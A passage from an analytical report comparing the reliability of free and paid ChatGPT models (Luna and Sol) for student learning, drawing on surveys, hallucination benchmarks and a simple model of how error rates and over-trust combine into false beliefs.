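These are beliefs rather than measurements of anyone's thinking, and Schwartz points out that believing in the harm doesn't prove it. Many respondents must also have been judging the effect on other people, since they don't use AI themselves. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that 78% of students who don't use AI said it harms critical thinking, compared with 60% of those who do. Some non-users may avoid AI because they think it is harmful, while users may have found it less harmful than they expected or may not want to believe it is harming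 them. Still, most users said AI does harm even though they had chosen to use it.

Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) surveyed American teens. Of those who used AI, 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments, while 66% said it helped them understand their schoolwork and not just finish it faster. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some teens must have said both. Both can be true, because a student can follow a solution and still be unable to produce one. The organisation's claim that nearly two-thirds of these teens offload critical thinking is less convincing, because it includes those who improve an AI answer with what they know, which can require a good deal of thought.

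Principals seem more worried than students. Education Week (2025) reports a College Board survey in which 87% of principals said AI could make students less likely to develop critical thinking skills. In the same survey, 45% of students worried that it could erode skills in areas like memory or learning. The two findings are worded differently, so the comparison is rough.

Advocates of access accept part of this argument. Khan concluded from the first Khanmigo that his team had to make "productive struggle harder to sidestep." OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes promising results from a tutoring mode, but acknowledges that most research doesn't capture how AI affects learning over time. The main disagreement is therefore about the ordinary chatbots most students use, which aren't designed for tutoring.

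### Where the views conflict

Giving free users a better model would partly address The Decoder's complaint, and they would see fewer errors. But it would also give them more reason to defer to the chatbot. A student who keeps catching a chatbot's algebra mistakes has to work through the steps to check them. Once mistakes become rare, checking seems like a waste of time, and it may well be for someone who only wants the right answer. A student who stops checking also stops practising algebra. OpenAI could therefore worsen the problem Schwartz worries about by keeping its promise to make free answers more reliable.

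The worries about unequal quality and lost effort suggest different predictions about students who pay for AI. If lost effort is the main problem, subscribers might get better homework grades, because their tool can do more of the work correctly, but do no better, or even worse, in exams without AI. If better explanations matter more, subscribers should do better in both. A simple comparison of subscribers with other students wouldn't show which prediction is right, because students who pay may also be richer or more motivated.

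Warnings about trusting chatbots can also conflict with access. Telling people to check every answer should reduce over-reliance, and checking gives them practice in thinking. But students with no textbook or tutor may have little to check an answer against. If warnings lead them to reject correct explanations, they will be harmed most, because they had the most to gain from access.

### Counting false beliefs

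A simple measure, the error rate multiplied by the over-reliance rate, can make part of this dispute more precise:

false beliefs per 100 questions = 100 × error rate × share of wrong answers accepted.

Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong, and a fairly careful user accepts 40% of the wrong answers. A new model then halves the error rate. These numbers are invented.

| Situation | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of them accepted | False beliefs per 100 |
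|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| New model, same habits | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| New model, more trust | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| New model, complete trust | 10 | 100% | 10 |

If the model makes half as many errors and the user's habits stay the same, the user's false beliefs also fall by half. If the share of errors the user accepts rises to 70%, false beliefs fall only from 8 to 7. If the user comes to accept everything, they end up with more false beliefs than before. The share could rise because the user checks less, or because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

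Growing trust can do only limited damage, because nobody can accept more than 100% of wrong answers. Someone who accepted 80% of them from the old model would go from 16 false beliefs to at most 10 with the new one. Careless users therefore benefit from better models almost regardless of how much more they trust them, but careful users could end up worse off.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's figure. Suppose wrong answers to students' questions also fell by 62%. Anyone who had been accepting more than 38% of wrong answers would then end up with fewer false beliefs, even if they accepted everything the new model told them. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted 73% of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the AI. For users like them, false beliefs would fall by at least 48%, so more trust could cancel only part of the benefit of the better model.

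By this measure, it also matters whether free users know that their model is weaker. A subscriber who gets 6 wrong answers in every 100 and accepts 90% of them ends up with 5.4 false beliefs. A free user who gets 10 wrong answers in every 100, but accepts only half of them because they know the model is weaker, ends up with 5.

To assess the case for access, we would also need to count the true beliefs people gain and know what they would have believed without the chatbot. A student who would have formed 15 false beliefs per 100 questions from friends and half-remembered lessons is better off forming 7 with the chatbot. The measure also can't detect lost effort, because a student who accepts 100 correct answers has no false beliefs but may be unable to work out any of them alone.

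### Questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could help answer:

1. Which model do free and paying users get? The complaint about unequal quality requires a real difference, and is more serious if users don't know about it.
2. How often are the answers wrong, for each model and kind of question? The case for access is much stronger if errors are rare on the questions learners actually ask.
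3. Can users tell a weak explanation from a strong one? If they can, fluent writing is less of a danger, and free users can protect themselves.
4. Do people check answers before accepting them? This determines how many of a model's errors become false beliefs.
5. What does a wrong explanation do to a learner? Occasional errors may be a small price for access if learners soon correct them, but not if later lessons build on them.
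6. Does relying on correct answers weaken learning? If it does, more accurate models won't solve the problem and may make it worse.
7. What reduces misplaced trust? A good remedy would lead people to reject more wrong answers without also rejecting the right ones.

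## Which model free and paying users get

As of early December 2026, free ChatGPT users get Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's range, and so do subscribers to Go, a plan cheaper than Plus. Subscribers to Plus and higher plans get Sol, a larger model. OpenAI has changed its default models several times since 2023, and the gap between the free and paid models has narrowed and then widened again.

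### How the defaults changed

In 2023, free users had GPT-3.5, while subscribers could use GPT-4, which scored twice as high on McGee and Sadler's statistics exam. In 2024, OpenAI gave free users a limited number of messages with GPT-4o, then its main model, before switching them to a smaller one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini as this fallback in May 2025. A free user who asked many questions during an evening's homework could therefore get worse answers to the later ones.

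GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a router, a program that sent easy questions to a quick model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which does more intermediate work before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the router's effect. The use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Evidently, even subscribers had rarely chosen the reasoning models they were paying for.

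OpenAI withdrew the router for Free and Go users in December 2025. The company's notice, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, gave the reason as "to maximise choice". Free users would get the quick model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI told Wired that these users preferred the standard chat experience, which may be true because reasoning models are slower. Fewer than one in a hundred had used a reasoning model when they had to pick it themselves, so most of the hard questions that the router had been sending to reasoning models probably went back to the quick model.

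From March 2026, the "Thinking" option also gave users different models depending on their plan. Free users got GPT-5.4 mini, while subscribers got the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking and dropped to GPT-5.4 mini only after reaching a usage limit.

Free and paying users' default models were closest in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant became the standard model for everyone. NDTV's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT a smarter, sharper default model* notes that only paying customers could still use the full GPT-5.5. Free users could also send fewer messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes limited access in each five-hour window for free users and 160 messages every three hours for Go and Plus users, after which a mini version took over.

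In August OpenAI gave the two groups different defaults, GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go and GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro, and removed the limit on free text chats. A free user in June had the same default model as a subscriber but could run out of messages. Since August, a free user has had a smaller model from the first message and can keep asking. The old arrangement was closer to equal for someone with two or three questions a day, while the new one is more useful to someone who works through a whole problem sheet with ChatGPT's help. (Luna did make fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's own test.)

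GPT-6 followed in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October assign GPT-6 Sol to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts, and GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go. The headline *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) was therefore accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that everyone would get the same model. On 24 November, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that was tuned for ordinary chats and better at understanding images, following instructions and doing web research. Free and Go users stayed on Luna.

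| From | Default for free users | Default for Plus subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 available to select |
| May 2025 | GPT-4o, then GPT-4.1 mini after a limit | GPT-4o, with other models available to select |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 with router | GPT-5 with router |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, no router | GPT-5.2 with router |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, no router | GPT-5.5 Instant with router |
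| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, according to the release notes | GPT-6 Sol |
| November 2026 | Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol, as it rolls out |

OpenAI's documents conflict on which Luna model free users now have. The October release notes name GPT-6 Luna, but *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* name GPT-5.6 Luna, even though OpenAI has revised the second recently enough to cover GPT-6.2. Those passages may be out of date, or the October rollout to free users may have stalled.

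### One hard question from two accounts

Suppose two physics students, one with a free ChatGPT account and one with a Plus subscription, ask it why a spinning top circles slowly instead of falling over. Both also want a derivation of how fast it circles.

When the free student submits the question, Luna answers quickly, and no router sends the question to a stronger model. If the student selects Think before submitting, the model stays the same but its reasoning effort changes, so Luna does more intermediate work before it answers. This should help with the derivation, where each line builds on the one before, and it gives Luna more chance to catch an algebra mistake. In a desktop browser, Think is in the message box, but on a phone the student has to open a menu and choose "Think harder", which they are presumably less likely to do.

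The Plus student's question goes to Sol. A slider that OpenAI added in August sets how much work Sol does, and at the lowest setting, Instant, it answers every question quickly. Until 14 September, ChatGPT could switch a Plus or Pro user from Instant to Thinking when a question seemed to need it. OpenAI then ended these switches, except those made for safety. OpenAI warns that typing "think harder" or "think deeply" won't move a Plus or Pro user to a different thinking level either, so the student has to move the slider to Medium or High. If they reach their limit at those levels, ChatGPT may continue with another model.

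| Plan | Model in ordinary chats | How to get more working |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna | Think (still Luna) |
| Plus | Sol | Medium or High on the slider (still Sol) |
| Pro, from $100 a month | Sol | Medium, High or Extra High (still Sol), or GPT-6 Pro, which runs on the larger Astra |

A student on the free plan who presses Think therefore gets a small model, Luna, working at length, while a subscriber who leaves the slider on Instant gets a larger one, Sol, answering at once. It isn't obvious which will explain the top better. Extra working helps most with long chains of steps, and a larger model helps most with rare facts, so Luna might well produce the better derivation and Sol the better account of what happens to a real top on a rough table. A subscriber can get a stronger combination than either of these, but only by moving the slider off Instant.

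The Decoder doubted that a choice of five reasoning levels would help people much, since users had largely ignored the earlier menu of models, where the choice probably mattered more. Altman's figures support this doubt. Now that the router is gone for both free and paying users, we expect many hard questions from subscribers, as well as from free users, to get quick answers.

Fallbacks to another model now mainly affect paying users. Free users have no cap on everyday text messages, so sending many of them doesn't trigger a switch from Luna to a smaller model. Users on the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance switch automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking, a model from an older family, at the Medium level.

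The plans have also differed in how much text the model can process at once. In June 2026, OpenAI listed this context window as 16,000 tokens for free users of GPT-5.5 Instant and 32,000 for Plus. At roughly three words to four tokens, 16,000 tokens is about 12,000 words, including both the student's messages and ChatGPT's replies. A long textbook chapter could use up most of it. When a free conversation is full, ChatGPT may offer to start a new one from a summary, but OpenAI cautions that the summary can leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the user wrote. If a definition or sign convention is lost halfway through a derivation, the next explanation could be inconsistent with the last.

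ChatGPT's voice model also depends on the subscriber's plan. Since September, Go subscribers have had a mini version, while Plus subscribers have had the full one.

### What the screen tells the user

The names Luna and Sol are prominent in OpenAI's announcements but much less so in the product. Users can't select Luna in an ordinary chat. OpenAI explains that subscribers will find GPT-6 Sol listed as "GPT-6" in the menu. The newer menu lists it as "Latest". If the October release notes are right, a free user and a subscriber could both truthfully say that they use GPT-6 and have no reason to suspect that they mean different models.

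In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked. This helps only those who already suspect that the model matters and know what the name in the reply implies. The help pages contain more detail, but a student asking about spinning tops has little reason to read them.

OpenAI hints to free users that better answers are available. An image in its August announcement shows a dialog headed "Get smarter answers", which offers an upgrade to Plus or the option to turn on deeper reasoning. But the dialog doesn't distinguish between getting a larger model and getting more reasoning by the same model. Someone who chooses the free option could reasonably believe that they now have what subscribers have.

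A setting can also keep its name while the model's thinking time changes. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at its Standard and Light settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally reduced the Extended setting, which subscribers chose when they wanted more thorough answers. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, and the setting was labelled "Extended" throughout. The company also notes that thinking times aren't comparable across models, so after an upgrade, users can't judge an answer by how long a good one took on the old model.

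The model behind an old conversation can also change. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing chats continued on newer ones. The newer models were probably better, but a student returning to a chat from the previous term would have been talking to a different model.

### One tone for quick and deep answers

Readers might still be able to tell a quick answer from a carefully worked one by its style. In August, OpenAI set out to bring the tone and behaviour of Instant and Thinking closer together, which would make this harder. Its aim was for moving to a higher setting to feel like the model taking extra time, "not like you're switching to a different model". For subscribers this impression is accurate, because Sol now produces both kinds of answer.

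A consistent tone lets a student ask for more depth without having to adjust to a new manner. Differences in tone can also mislead, since a drier, more formal answer may seem more rigorous without being so. But if the old Instant answers sounded chattier than the Thinking ones, regular users could have learned to treat the chatty ones with more caution. That cue would have been crude, and there is no evidence in OpenAI's announcement that anyone relied on it. Once the two sound alike, though, a reader who has forgotten where the slider is set has one less way to tell which kind of answer they are reading.

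OpenAI stated this aim for Sol's quick and deep answers, but didn't say that Luna should sound like Sol. The two may well sound alike, since small models can easily reproduce tone and OpenAI has been revising the style of its free models too. It said its updates to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant in the first half of 2026 would bring fewer unnecessary caveats, a more natural manner and more readable text. If some of the removed caveats were warranted, readers lost warnings that were more useful than tone.

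Length and waiting time are the two remaining cues, but waiting time is becoming less clear. GPT-6 can start showing an answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then add further findings. A student in a hurry might read the opening and leave before the model finishes. In earlier versions, when the router sent a question to GPT-5.5 Thinking and the reasoning was brief, ChatGPT didn't always show that any had taken place.

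The study tools also look the same on every plan. OpenAI added interactive quizzes in August and flashcards in September for both free users and subscribers, which is good for access. But a flashcard has room for only a short answer and no reasoning, so if Luna writes a free user's cards and gets one wrong, that card will look like a correct one. The student may then practise the wrong answer many times.

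### How many people pay

Most students who use AI don't pay for it, even at Middlebury and Harvard, as the earlier surveys show. Students at such universities can probably afford subscriptions more easily than most ChatGPT users, so the share of users who pay worldwide is likely lower.

These figures don't directly give the share of people who get a larger model. Some of the students may have been paying another company, and anyone who buys Go today pays OpenAI but gets Luna. Universities can also buy accounts for their students, who may then get better models without paying. Administrators may control which models are available in these workspaces, so students at different universities could have different choices without knowing why. Most people who learn from ChatGPT get Luna, though, and if old habits persist, they usually use it without Think.

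### Other chatbots and search summaries

Anthropic also reserves its strongest models for subscribers. When GPT-5.5 Instant became free to everyone in May 2026, NDTV contrasted it with Claude Opus 4.7, which only paying users could access. The comparison favors OpenAI because it sets OpenAI's quick default model against Anthropic's top model, and OpenAI was also charging for its full GPT-5.5 at the time.

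People who read AI summaries in search results are less able to judge what they are reading. A ChatGPT user who is unhappy with an explanation can at least press Think or ask which model wrote it. Someone who reads two sentences at the top of a search page may not think to ask which model wrote them.

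## How often the answers are wrong, by model and by kind of question

A chatbot's error rate depends on the questions it is asked. The same model can be reliable on school biology and poor on obscure case law, and it will usually do better if it can search the web or decline to answer. The gap between Luna, which free ChatGPT users get, and Sol, which subscribers get, also varies with the questions. It looks small in OpenAI's best-known figures and much larger in some others.

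### Obscure facts from memory

One way to compare models is to ask them for facts without letting them look anything up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, built by the team at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. An automated program wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health, software and the humanities. The team wanted questions only an expert could answer, and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. For example, models had to give the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

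The models had no search or other tools. Their instructions were to answer only if confident, because declining was better than being wrong. A separate model graded each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

Artificial Analysis reports two rates:

- Accuracy (*a*) = right answers ÷ all questions
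- Hallucination rate (*h*) = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not get right

A hallucination rate of 80% means that when a model fails to produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one 80% of the time, and otherwise declines or gets the answer partly right. It doesn't mean that 80% of all the model's answers are false.

Someone reading an answer needs a different number, which is the chance that it is right given that the model chose to answer. Wrong answers make up (1 − *a*)*h* of all questions, so if we leave out the partly correct ones,

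share right when the model answers = *a* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It got 16 of every 100 questions right and gave wrong answers to 26% of the other 84, or about 22. Of the about 38 answers that were clearly right or wrong, 42% were right.

| Model (2025) | Right per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Right when it answers |
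|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 49% | 31 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 81% | 49 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26% | 22 | 42% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the wrong answers and hallucination rate are instead calculated from its accuracy and overall score.

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but when either model gave an answer, it was about equally likely to be right. When GPT-5 didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, while Haiku usually declined to answer. Which model is better for a reader depends on whether they have another source. If a chatbot declines, a student with a library nearby loses little and may find the right answer elsewhere. A student with no other source gets 39 right answers from GPT-5 and only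 16 from Haiku, but can't tell GPT-5's right answers from its 49 wrong ones.

The overall score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36, because only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

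### Knowing more and guessing less

Newer models do far better. The best score in 2025 was 4.8, while Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a score of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because for version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, corrected or clarified some others, and added new ones. Most models, however, score lower on the new questions than on the old.

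Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its score together imply an accuracy of about 59%, with 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it is right about 93% of the time when it answers. Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's large models, has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it is right about 76% of the time when it answers.

OpenAI's recent models have tended to guess. When GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a rate of 51% for the new GPT-6 Astra, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort, with no loss of accuracy. Out of 100 questions, a model that knows half the answers would get 46 wrong at a hallucination rate of 92% and about 26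 wrong at 51%.

Astra, however, is the model behind the most expensive ChatGPT plan. The available figures for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are best treated as provisional because they come from an aggregator, and their benchmark version and effort settings are unconfirmed.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Declined or partly right | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.1 | 29.7 | 19.2 | 63% |
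| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 43.0 | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.6 | 47.9 | 12.5 | 45% |

If these figures are roughly right, Luna gives about 60% more wrong answers than Sol, and on obscure facts it is wrong more often than it is right. Haiku, another small model, gets even fewer questions right but gives less than half as many wrong answers as Luna, because it declines to answer much more often. Luna's size therefore can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI might be able to make free answers considerably more reliable by training Luna to decline more often, without giving free users a larger model.

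Guessing is probably more common in ordinary chats than in the test, because few students tell ChatGPT to answer only if it is confident. A model that guesses despite that instruction is unlikely to be more cautious without it. On the other hand, ChatGPT can search the web, and most students ask about topics less obscure than coal coke, which may make wrong answers less common.

### OpenAI's own tests

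OpenAI's test on financial, medical and legal questions suggests a much smaller gap. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 62% fewer flawed responses than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer, so Luna gave only about a fifth more flawed responses than Sol.

But these prompts were one of three sets, and Luna came closest to Sol on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the August update, describes all three: prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts; conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error; and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI calls high stakes. Sol reduced errors by roughly 60% on all three sets. Luna reduced them by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts but only about 30% on the other two sets.

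| Prompt set | Errors left with Luna, per 100 from GPT-5.5 Instant | Errors left with Sol | Luna compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 38 | 32 | About 20% more |
| Factuality-heavy conversations | About 70 | About 40 | About 75% more |
| Conversations flagged by users | About 70 | About 40 | About 75% more |

The high-stakes row uses the more precise figures from OpenAI's announcement. The other two rows use rounded figures, so the 75% could easily be 60% or 90%, but the difference between the rows is still large. A free user may lose little by having Luna when asking about a tax rule, but quite a lot when asking an ordinary factual question. Most questions from students seem closer to the factuality-heavy set than to the high-stakes one, so the announcement's figures probably understate the gap for learners.

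Free users still gained from the update on every set, though by much less than subscribers on two of the three.

OpenAI used a language model with web access to find the errors. The company measured both the percentage of claims that were wrong and the percentage of responses with at least one wrong claim. It chose prompts on which its models were likely to fail, and warns that the results don't show how often people encounter errors in everyday use.

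The set of flagged conversations has another bias. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, it will probably do better when retested on questions it got wrong, even if it hasn't improved, because some of the first failures were bad luck. A new model benefits in the same way when its developer tests it on an old model's failures, which could exaggerate the progress since earlier models. This should have less effect on the comparison between Luna and Sol, since both were new. The set also leaves out errors that no user noticed.

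### Health questions from patients and clinicians

Two health tests provide a second comparison of Luna and Sol across different kinds of question. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI grades the models' replies against criteria written by physicians. HealthBench Professional tests models on the work clinicians do. The scores, out of 100, reflect useful and safe advice as well as correct facts, so a score of 55 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were wrong.

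| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's lead over Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 1.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 | 2.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 | 9.9 |

Sol and Luna score so closely on the general test that a patient might never notice the difference. On the professional test, Sol's lead over Luna is larger than Luna's lead over the model it replaced. Clinicians' tasks presumably require more specialised knowledge and more steps of reasoning, and a larger model should be better at both.

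If a similar pattern held in education, a schoolchild asking what mitosis is would lose little by using the free model, while a medical student working through a difficult case would lose more. But hard questions may not always widen the gap. Both models did badly on HealthBench Hard, and Sol was only slightly ahead.

### Why the gap changes size

Search is the most obvious reason for a small gap. A large model's main advantage on AA-Omniscience is that it has room for more rare facts. If both models can open the same web page, the smaller one can look the fact up instead of recalling it. OpenAI attributed the August improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol partly to better use of the sources it finds, which suggests that search mattered in its tests. This would also explain why Sol had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5.5 when Artificial Analysis tested it from memory in July, but made far fewer errors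 than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's tests a month later. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had also revised Sol in between and the comparison models were different.

Search could explain why Luna did so much better on one of OpenAI's sets than on the other two only if it helped more with that set, which is possible. Tax thresholds and drug doses appear on easy-to-find official pages that state them plainly, while an ordinary conversation may depend on a fact scattered across several poor sources. OpenAI may also have put more effort into training Luna on medicine, law and finance, where mistakes do the most damage. Its report doesn't show which explanation is right.

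Artificial Analysis removes questions that have become too easy, because a question that every model gets right can't help rank them. This makes the test better at distinguishing between models but a worse guide to ordinary use. If two models both answered the same 99% of school questions correctly and one did far better on the remaining 1%, a test of only that 1% would show a large gap.

The July and September results from Artificial Analysis also came from models at maximum reasoning effort. A free user who doesn't press Think, or a subscriber who leaves the slider on Instant, gets much less. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest setting because most people use it, though the report doesn't make clear whether this policy covers the factual tests. More effort probably helps little with an isolated fact such as a date, but it could help a model detect that its first answer conflicts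 with other facts it has learned.

Finally, OpenAI has an interest in the results of its own tests, and it chose the prompts. Artificial Analysis is independent of OpenAI, though its current grader is an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its grading task is easier, because the grader only has to compare a short reply with a known answer. OpenAI's grader has to find mistakes in a whole response by searching the web, and may miss some. If it missed the same proportion of Luna's and Sol's mistakes, the comparison between them would still hold. If Sol's mistakes were harder to find, the test would overstate its advantage over Luna.

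OpenAI's figures still have some value despite the company's interest in them. It published the less flattering results for Luna itself, though in a report that few users will read. Those results agree surprisingly well with provisional results from AA-Omniscience, where Luna gave about 60% more wrong answers than Sol. The two tests cover different generations of the models and count errors differently, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that the high-stakes set is the exception, and a gap of well over half seems a better guess for hard factual questions in general.

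The newer models may have changed this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has sections on hallucinations and on cases flagged by users. According to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) ("GPT-6 free from today, with fewer refusals and more words"), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI found that both models beat their GPT-5.6 versions on almost every measure of factual accuracy. If both improved by the same proportion, both would make fewer errors, but Luna would still make about 75% more than Sol on the broader prompt sets.

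### From single facts to explanations

A student who asks why the sky is blue gets a paragraph or more, with many claims in it. Even a low error rate for each claim can add up. If each of *n* claims has a chance *q* of being wrong, and the errors are independent,

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance of error per claim, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing a mistake. This may partly explain why the old ChatGPT models in Gupta and colleagues' algebra study did so much better on final answers than in tutoring conversations.

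We should be careful with OpenAI's 62% and 68% because they count responses with at least one error, and a model could improve on that measure just by writing less. GPT-5.6 did write less on the general health test, where the average response fell from 1,922 characters with GPT-5.5 Instant to 1,567 with Luna and 1,514 with Sol. But by the formula, cutting a 20-claim answer to 16 claims would lower the chance of an error only from 18% to 15%, a reduction of less than a fifth. Unless the financial, medical and legal answers shrank far more than the health ones, most of the improvement must have come from getting more claims right.

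GPT-6's answers, by contrast, have become longer. 华尔街见闻 reports that Luna's average answer on HealthBench Professional grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289, and Sol's from 2,894 to 4,360. If the number of claims grew in proportion, a 20-claim answer from Luna would now contain 36 claims. With a 1% chance of error per claim, the chance of at least one error would rise from 18% to 30%. To keep it at 18%, Luna's error rate would have to be about 0.6% per claim. A student could therefore get flawed answers more often from a model that makes fewer errors per claim.

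Longer answers can still be better, and some errors matter more than others, but a count of flawed responses doesn't account for either. An extra example may help a student understand, and OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length because long answers tend to satisfy more of the physicians' criteria. A wrong date in an aside about who discovered something matters less to a physics student than a wrong sign in the second line of a derivation. Each line of a derivation uses the one before, so one slip can make everything after it wrong.

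The earlier results suggest that, for coursework, the difficulty of the question matters at least as much as the choice of model. Ren and colleagues found faulty methods far more often in Olympiad problems than in easy textbook ones, so a subscriber asking Olympiad questions may well see more bad reasoning than a free user doing routine homework. Measurements of the gap between paid and free models can also go out of date with the next release. On McGee and Sadler's statistics exam, the paid model's lead shrank by three-quarters when OpenAI replaced its free model.

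We should also expect the gap to differ between explanations and facts. Search can supply a melting point, but it helps less with a proof that nobody has written out for that problem. The student then depends on the model's reasoning, and AA-Omniscience and OpenAI's factual tests provide little evidence of how reliable that reasoning is.

### What would settle the size of the gap

To compare Luna and Sol in ordinary use, we need to know how much their error rates differ on each kind of question and how common each kind is. Suppose, using invented error rates, that Luna makes 75% more errors than Sol on all questions, and that a student asks four routine questions for every hard one.

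| Kind of question | Share of questions | Sol wrong | Luna wrong | Extra errors with Luna, per 100 questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 1% | 1.75% | 0.6 |
| Hard | 20% | 20% | 35% | 3.0 |

The student with Luna gets 3.6 more wrong answers per 100 questions, and five-sixths of them are on the hard questions. A student who asked only routine questions would get fewer than one extra wrong answer per 100, while one who asked half routine and half hard questions would get about 8. The same 75% could therefore be a trivial or a serious disadvantage, depending on how many of the student's questions are hard.

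A good study would start with a random sample of questions that learners have asked, including follow-ups. Researchers would put each question to a free account and a Plus account, first with search and effort left as most users leave them, then with Think on and the effort slider raised. Teachers who didn't know which model wrote each answer would mark every claim, decide whether any mistake affected the main point, and note when the model declined to answer. Repeating the questions would show whether a model gives a bad answer every time or only sometimes.

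If Sol were wrong on 4% of questions and Luna on 7%, such a study would need about 900 questions per model to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Asking both models the same questions could reduce that number. Comparing the models separately on algebra, history and chemistry would require about that many questions for each subject, and marking whole explanations takes much longer than marking short answers.

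OpenAI could do this most easily, because it has the conversations and knows which model answered them. Outside researchers could collect questions from students who agree to share them, but those students might leave out the ones they were embarrassed to ask. The researchers would also have to finish marking the answers before OpenAI changed the models again.

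## Whether users can tell a weak explanation from a strong one

On hard factual questions, Luna, ChatGPT's free model, probably makes well over 1.5 times as many errors as Sol, the model for subscribers. Students who could see the difference would treat Luna's answers with more caution. Critics of free chatbots often assume that students can't tell and trust both models equally. This may well be true, but it is mostly an inference, because the most relevant experiments either compare models on tasks other than teaching or test whether readers can tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

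### When readers don't know which model wrote the answer

One of the closest tests of a weak model against a strong one is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), which studied small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 online workers compared the small models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the small models' answers as equal or better. Yet automated tests showed that the small models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT in factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

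ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it both answered a question about how one method of training programs by trial and error improves on another. Both answers gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong.

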